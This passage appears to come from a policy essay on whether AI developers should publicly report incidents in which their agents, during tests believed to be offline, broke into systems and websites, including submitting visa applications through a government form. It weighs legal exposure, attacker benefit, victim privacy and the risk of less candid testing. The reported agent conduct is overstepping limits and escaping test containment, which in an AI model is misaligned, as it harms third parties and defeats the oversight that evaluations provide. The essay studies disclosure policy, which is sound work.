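Anthropic also arranged for METR to review its incidents. In July Anthropic said the terms under discussion included access to all transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models, which would be broader access than METR first had at OpenAI. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, but the review has already been useful, because Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering transcripts for it.

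### Arguments for holding back

Companies reasonably worry about legal exposure. Attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after it disclosed its break-ins, while Google avoided publicity for seven weeks by saying nothing. Lawyers will advise companies to stay silent if only those that disclose are subpoenaed.

Legal protection for reports could reduce this problem. The law could stop authorities from using a prompt report of an honest mistake as evidence against whoever sent it, but still let them act on other evidence. The protection shouldn't cover a company that knew its models were getting out and carried on. It also shouldn't limit victims' claims, since a company may have real losses if a model has copied its customer database.

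Detailed reports can help attackers. For example, a full account of how agents got through a package server would be useful to criminals while other companies still run the same software. The developer can avoid most of this risk by telling the software's maker immediately and publishing the method after the fix. The delay should have an end date, or a slow maker could postpone publication forever. Some techniques will remain useful to attackers after any single fix, and those details can stay out of public reports permanently.

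Victims' privacy is harder to protect, and leaving out names may not be enough. In October, Anthropic described its models' actions on some websites without naming the sites, and The New York Times soon reported that agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete and none were processed. A redacted account of an unusual event still gives journalists something to ask about. Reporting only totals is much safer, and loses very little information when the events are as ordinary as fetching a page.

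Disclosure can also cause alarm. A developer that announced 5,000 boundary violations would make headlines, even if it had run ten million tests and nearly all the violations were harmless. Willison joked in September that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", an imaginary ranking of developers by how often their models break the law. Publishing the number of runs and the grade of each violation would help, though some newspapers would print only the 5,000. But secrecy can make the eventual story worse. Google's break-ins became public anyway, as did its decision not to mention them.

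Less candid testing seems to me the most serious worry, because it could make the disclosures worthless. A company that expects embarrassment could run fewer difficult tests, monitor them less closely or stop inviting outsiders. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations suggests that the concern is not just an excuse.

Confidential reports and combined totals would weaken that incentive without removing it, since the regulator would still see the company's name. But if nothing is published, other organizations have less reason to check their own systems, as the events of 2026 suggest. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had gone public. That search exposed the fault at Irregular, after which OpenAI, Meta and Google learned about their own break-ins. The wiki researchers' report led Wikimedia to look at its own sites. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging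 Face in July, much of this might still be undiscovered.

These disclosures concerned serious breaches. A yearly total of fetched manual pages would not have prompted anyone to search their transcripts quickly, but a one-line notice of the cause might have. The notice could say "A test that we and our evaluator believed was offline had internet access" without naming a victim, describing a method of attack or admitting to a break-in.
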